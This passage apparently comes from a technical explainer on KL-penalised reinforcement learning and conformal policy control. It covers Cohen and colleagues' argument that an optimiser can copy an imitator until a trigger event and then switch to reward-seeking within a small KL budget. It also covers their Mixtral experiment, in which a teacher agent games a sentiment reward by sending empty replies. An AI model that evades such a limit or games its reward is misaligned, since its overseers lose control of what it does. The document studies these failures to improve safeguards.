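KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ over y of π(y | x) · ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. A new policy that raises the probability of B to 0.1 has a divergence from the reference of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), which is 0.14 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The divergence is 1.6 nats if the new policy gives B with probability 0.5, and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, if it always gives B.

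The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward responses. If the reward model scores B one point above A, B's probability rises from 1% to 2.7% at λ = 1, to 60% at λ = 0.2, and to 99.6% at λ = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference would stay at zero, but language models give almost every sequence some probability.

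The penalty is common, but some methods omit it. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in the training objective for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the same objective standard for such tasks but sets the penalty to zero, following other recent work.

### What the penalty leaves out

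The formula contains no measure of how much data support the reward estimate. The KL penalty for moving to B is the same whether B's score rests on 10,000 human ratings or on two, whereas Soft-SPIBB would restrict the move far more in the second case. If the reference policy produced the rated responses, its rare responses will also have few ratings, so the divergence carries some information about coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that it carries too little. The amount of data needed to judge a policy grows with the average of π/π_ref over that policy's responses, but the KL divergence averages only the logarithm of this ratio. If a policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in a thousand times, the ratio is 1,000 and the divergence is 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million response, the divergence doubles to 13.8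 nats, while the ratio, and with it the data requirement, rises a thousandfold.

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. They prove that their method is competitive with any policy the data cover well, the kind of guarantee that pessimism gives in other offline problems.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes the KL divergence as an expectation under the learned policy, and training then averages it over prompts. If a policy copies the reference on 999 of 1,000 prompts, and on the other always gives an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, its average divergence is only 0.0046 nats.

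The penalty's strength in an unfamiliar state depends on what the reference does there. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network trained to imitate experts. For each state, the network outputs a bell curve over actions. Away from the demonstrations the curve became extremely narrow, so the network was most confident where it had no data, and the penalty forced the robot to copy its poor guesses. This happens because the divergence between two bell curves includes the term (μ − μ_ref)² / 2σ_ref², where μ and μ_ref are their centres and σ_ref is the reference's width. A gap of 0.1 between the centres adds 0.5 nats at a width of 0.1, but 5,000 at a width of 0.001.

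Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The robots learned much better because the penalty weakened in unfamiliar states, leaving them free to explore. An agent meant to defer should instead have the least freedom where its data are thinnest.

### Why a good imitation leaves room for bad behaviour

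In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this freedom becomes dangerous when the optimiser is capable and its reward is flawed. Their reference policy is an ideal imitator, which applies Solomonoff induction to a record of trusted people's actions to predict what those people would do. In a new situation the record doesn't settle what they would do, so the imitator must give some probability to actions they would never take. The optimiser can then make those actions more likely.

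A new policy can be close to the imitator but far from the people it imitates. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the people always take A, while the imitator gives B a probability of 1%. The imitator is a success by the measure used in training, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes takes B and they never do.

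The main theorem gives an upper bound on how far the optimiser must diverge from the imitator to pursue reward. Its proof alters programs much as the Golden Handcuffs proof does, but adds an instruction to pursue reward once some event E has happened. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour at least about a millionth of its weight after E, however well the people it imitates have always behaved. Switching permanently to that behaviour then adds at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, of divergence over the rest of the agent's life.

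The 20 bits have to describe the event, the reward and a target level of performance. The target also depends on how well the imitator predicted the agent's history, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the length of its description is hard to interpret. The agent can copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole allowance. More training data barely help, because they rule out only simple events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

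Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can be worse. The only actions that then gain probability are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference policy perfectly copies the trusted people. A KL limit at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on Mixtral played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because a weak one had little effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave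 the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies, so continuing to send them used very little of the remainder. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty replies only some of the time.

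In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the divergence per token, but empty turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A limit per token therefore gives little protection in a long conversation.

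Ten nats of KL divergence are enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference policy gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence, although they did not count. Their evidence comes from six training runs, after they discarded a seventh that had earned too little reward. It supports the claim that an optimiser can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that those it imitates would rarely show. They did not test whether a new event would trigger such a switch, and the behaviour they observed would make for poor teaching but would not be catastrophic.

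Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference policy. It keeps a set of leading models of the trusted people, gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If three models give action B probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and give action A the rest, then B gets 0, A gets 0.7, and the agent asks for help 30% of the time. As long as the set contains the true model, no action gets more probability than the people themselves would give it. Any KL budget is then at least as strict as one measured against the people, and an action they never take stays impossible. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

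Nobody has found a practical way to compute this reference for a language model. A small ensemble could stand in for the set of leading models, but it might leave out the one that matters. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

### Choosing a cap from recorded outcomes

A budget of 10 nats does not correspond to any particular rate of failure. Users who care about failures have to find the right budget by trial and error, and the trials may themselves be unsafe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user state a tolerated risk α directly. Their method takes a safe policy π₀ with recorded outcomes and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested, and deploys a compromise:

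π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) )

The cap β limits the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high one gives the optimised policy.

Outcomes recorded under the safe policy can be used to estimate the risk of a policy that has never run. If a candidate takes some action three times as often as the safe policy does, each recorded outcome of that action counts three times. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions, but it does know how often each policy takes them, and that is all the reweighting needs. The method then chooses the cap as follows:

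1. Set aside some recorded actions and losses that played no part in training π₁. A loss might be 1 for a broken safety rule and 0 otherwise.
2. Start with a cap so low that the candidate is the safe policy.
3. Reweight the records for this candidate. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any action could have, and take the weighted average.
4. If the average is at most α, raise the cap and repeat step 3. Otherwise stop, and use the last cap that passed.

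Picking the most aggressive candidate whose estimated risk is acceptable would be subject to the optimizer's curse. Searching upwards from the safe end and adding the worst-case record make the choice more conservative.

Suppose the safe policy takes action A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the optimised policy takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The 1,000 records contain 900 cases of A, with 9 violations, and 100 cases of B, with 20. A cap of 1.5 limits each action to 1.5 times its probability under the safe policy. A stays at 0.2, which is below its limit of 1.35, and B falls from 0.8 to its limit of 0.15. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B, which makes B 4.3 times as likely as under the safe policy, well above the cap.

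| Cap β | Probability of B | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.076 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.109 |
| 8 (optimised policy) | 0.80 | 0.169 |

With α = 0.1, the search stops at a cap of 2 and uses 1.5. The agent then applies the cap by rejection sampling: it draws an action from the optimised policy, always accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.15/0.8 (about 19%), and draws again after a rejection. This takes about three draws per action on average. The agent needs no retraining when α changes, and it doesn't have to add up probabilities over every possible action, which would be impossible for long texts or protein sequences.

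The imaginary record makes the method cautious when data are scarce. Suppose there are only 20 records, 18 of A and 2 of B, with no violations. A cap of 0.5 passes with an estimated risk of 0.091, but a cap of 1 fails with 0.143, so the agent may take B only 20% of the time. With fewer than nine records, even the safe policy fails the test at α = 0.1.

### What the theorem promises

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

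expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

Here ε measures the stability of the chosen cap, as its average relative change when one calibration record replaces another. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the expected loss is at most 0.118. The guarantee therefore allows slightly more loss than the user asked for unless the cap is perfectly stable. It holds for a finite number of records, regardless of how the optimised policy was trained.

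The proof also needs the deployed policy to change smoothly with the cap. The formula for π_β ensures this automatically, because raising the cap by 10% cannot change any action's probability by more than a factor of 1.1. Other conditions depend on the application:

- The safe policy's true risk must already be at most α, and its recorded data must pass the test in step 3.
- Each policy must give some probability to every action that the other can take, and the agent must be able to compute these probabilities.
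- The mix of situations, and how the environment responds in them, must stay the same after deployment.

The theorem uses exact weights. If the records come from several earlier policies, computing those weights requires summing over every possible order of the records. The program treats the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

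The expected loss is also an average over calibration datasets. SPIBB's theorem limits the probability of getting a bad policy from an unlucky dataset. Under Prinster and colleagues' theorem, an unlucky dataset can produce a policy with a risk above α, as long as the average risk over all datasets is at most α.

### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

The medical experiment tests the calibration method without the cap on the policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The program deletes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can increase this loss, whereas earlier conformal methods assumed that stricter settings never do. For example, if two true claims and one false one remain, deleting a true claim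 raises the false share from a third to a half.

Prinster and colleagues tried 20 target risk levels from 0.5% to 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two established alternatives, and often many more. GPT-3.5 Turbo decided which claims were true by checking them against reference answers, so the results depend on its judgement.

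In the active learning experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records from a safe region and added ten, one at a time, preferring those its model was most uncertain about. The experimenters invented a safety rule that unusual records were likely to break. With α = 0.2, the cap kept the violation rate at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap. A violation did little harm in this experiment because it only made the record's label slightly noisier.

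The biomolecular experiment used an artificial test function that imitates protein design, with no real molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in which some combinations of neighbouring symbols were forbidden. Without a cap, the share of forbidden sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training. The cap held this share to the chosen level, α, while the sequences continued to improve. Settings of α above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one test, but few people would consider it safe in a hospital.

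In a further test on a two-dimensional problem with α = 0.4, the capped version of the method stayed well below 0.4 at all three settings, while standard constrained optimisation exceeded it every time.

### Average risk and rare cases

A visit count does not measure outcomes, so an action with 1,000 visits counts as known even if 300 of them ended in harm. SPIBB may still choose that action if its average return is high. Conformal policy control would reweight the 300 harmful outcomes and lower the cap if they pushed the estimated risk above α.

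But the guarantee limits only the average risk. Suppose 1% of patients have an allergy that means a certain drug always harms them. The safe policy gives the drug to one allergic patient in 1,000, and the optimised policy gives it to 999 in 1,000. For everyone else the two policies agree and do no harm. Among 100,000 recorded patients, about one will be an allergic patient who received the drug. Even after reweighting that case and adding the worst-case record, the estimated risk is about 0.02. At α = 0.1 the optimised policy is therefore allowed without restriction, and almost every allergic patient gets the drug. The guarantee still holds, because only 1% of all patients are harmed. A KL limit would do little to prevent this, since the average divergence is only 0.07 nats. SPIBB, with a threshold of ten visits and allergy recorded as part of the state, would keep the safe policy's rate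 of one in 1,000, because the data contain only one case of an allergic patient receiving the drug.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions than about a whole population. It also depends on who is in that population. If the clinic later specialises in allergies and 30% of its patients have this one, the same policy will harm that 30%, three times the stated tolerance, until someone recalibrates the cap.
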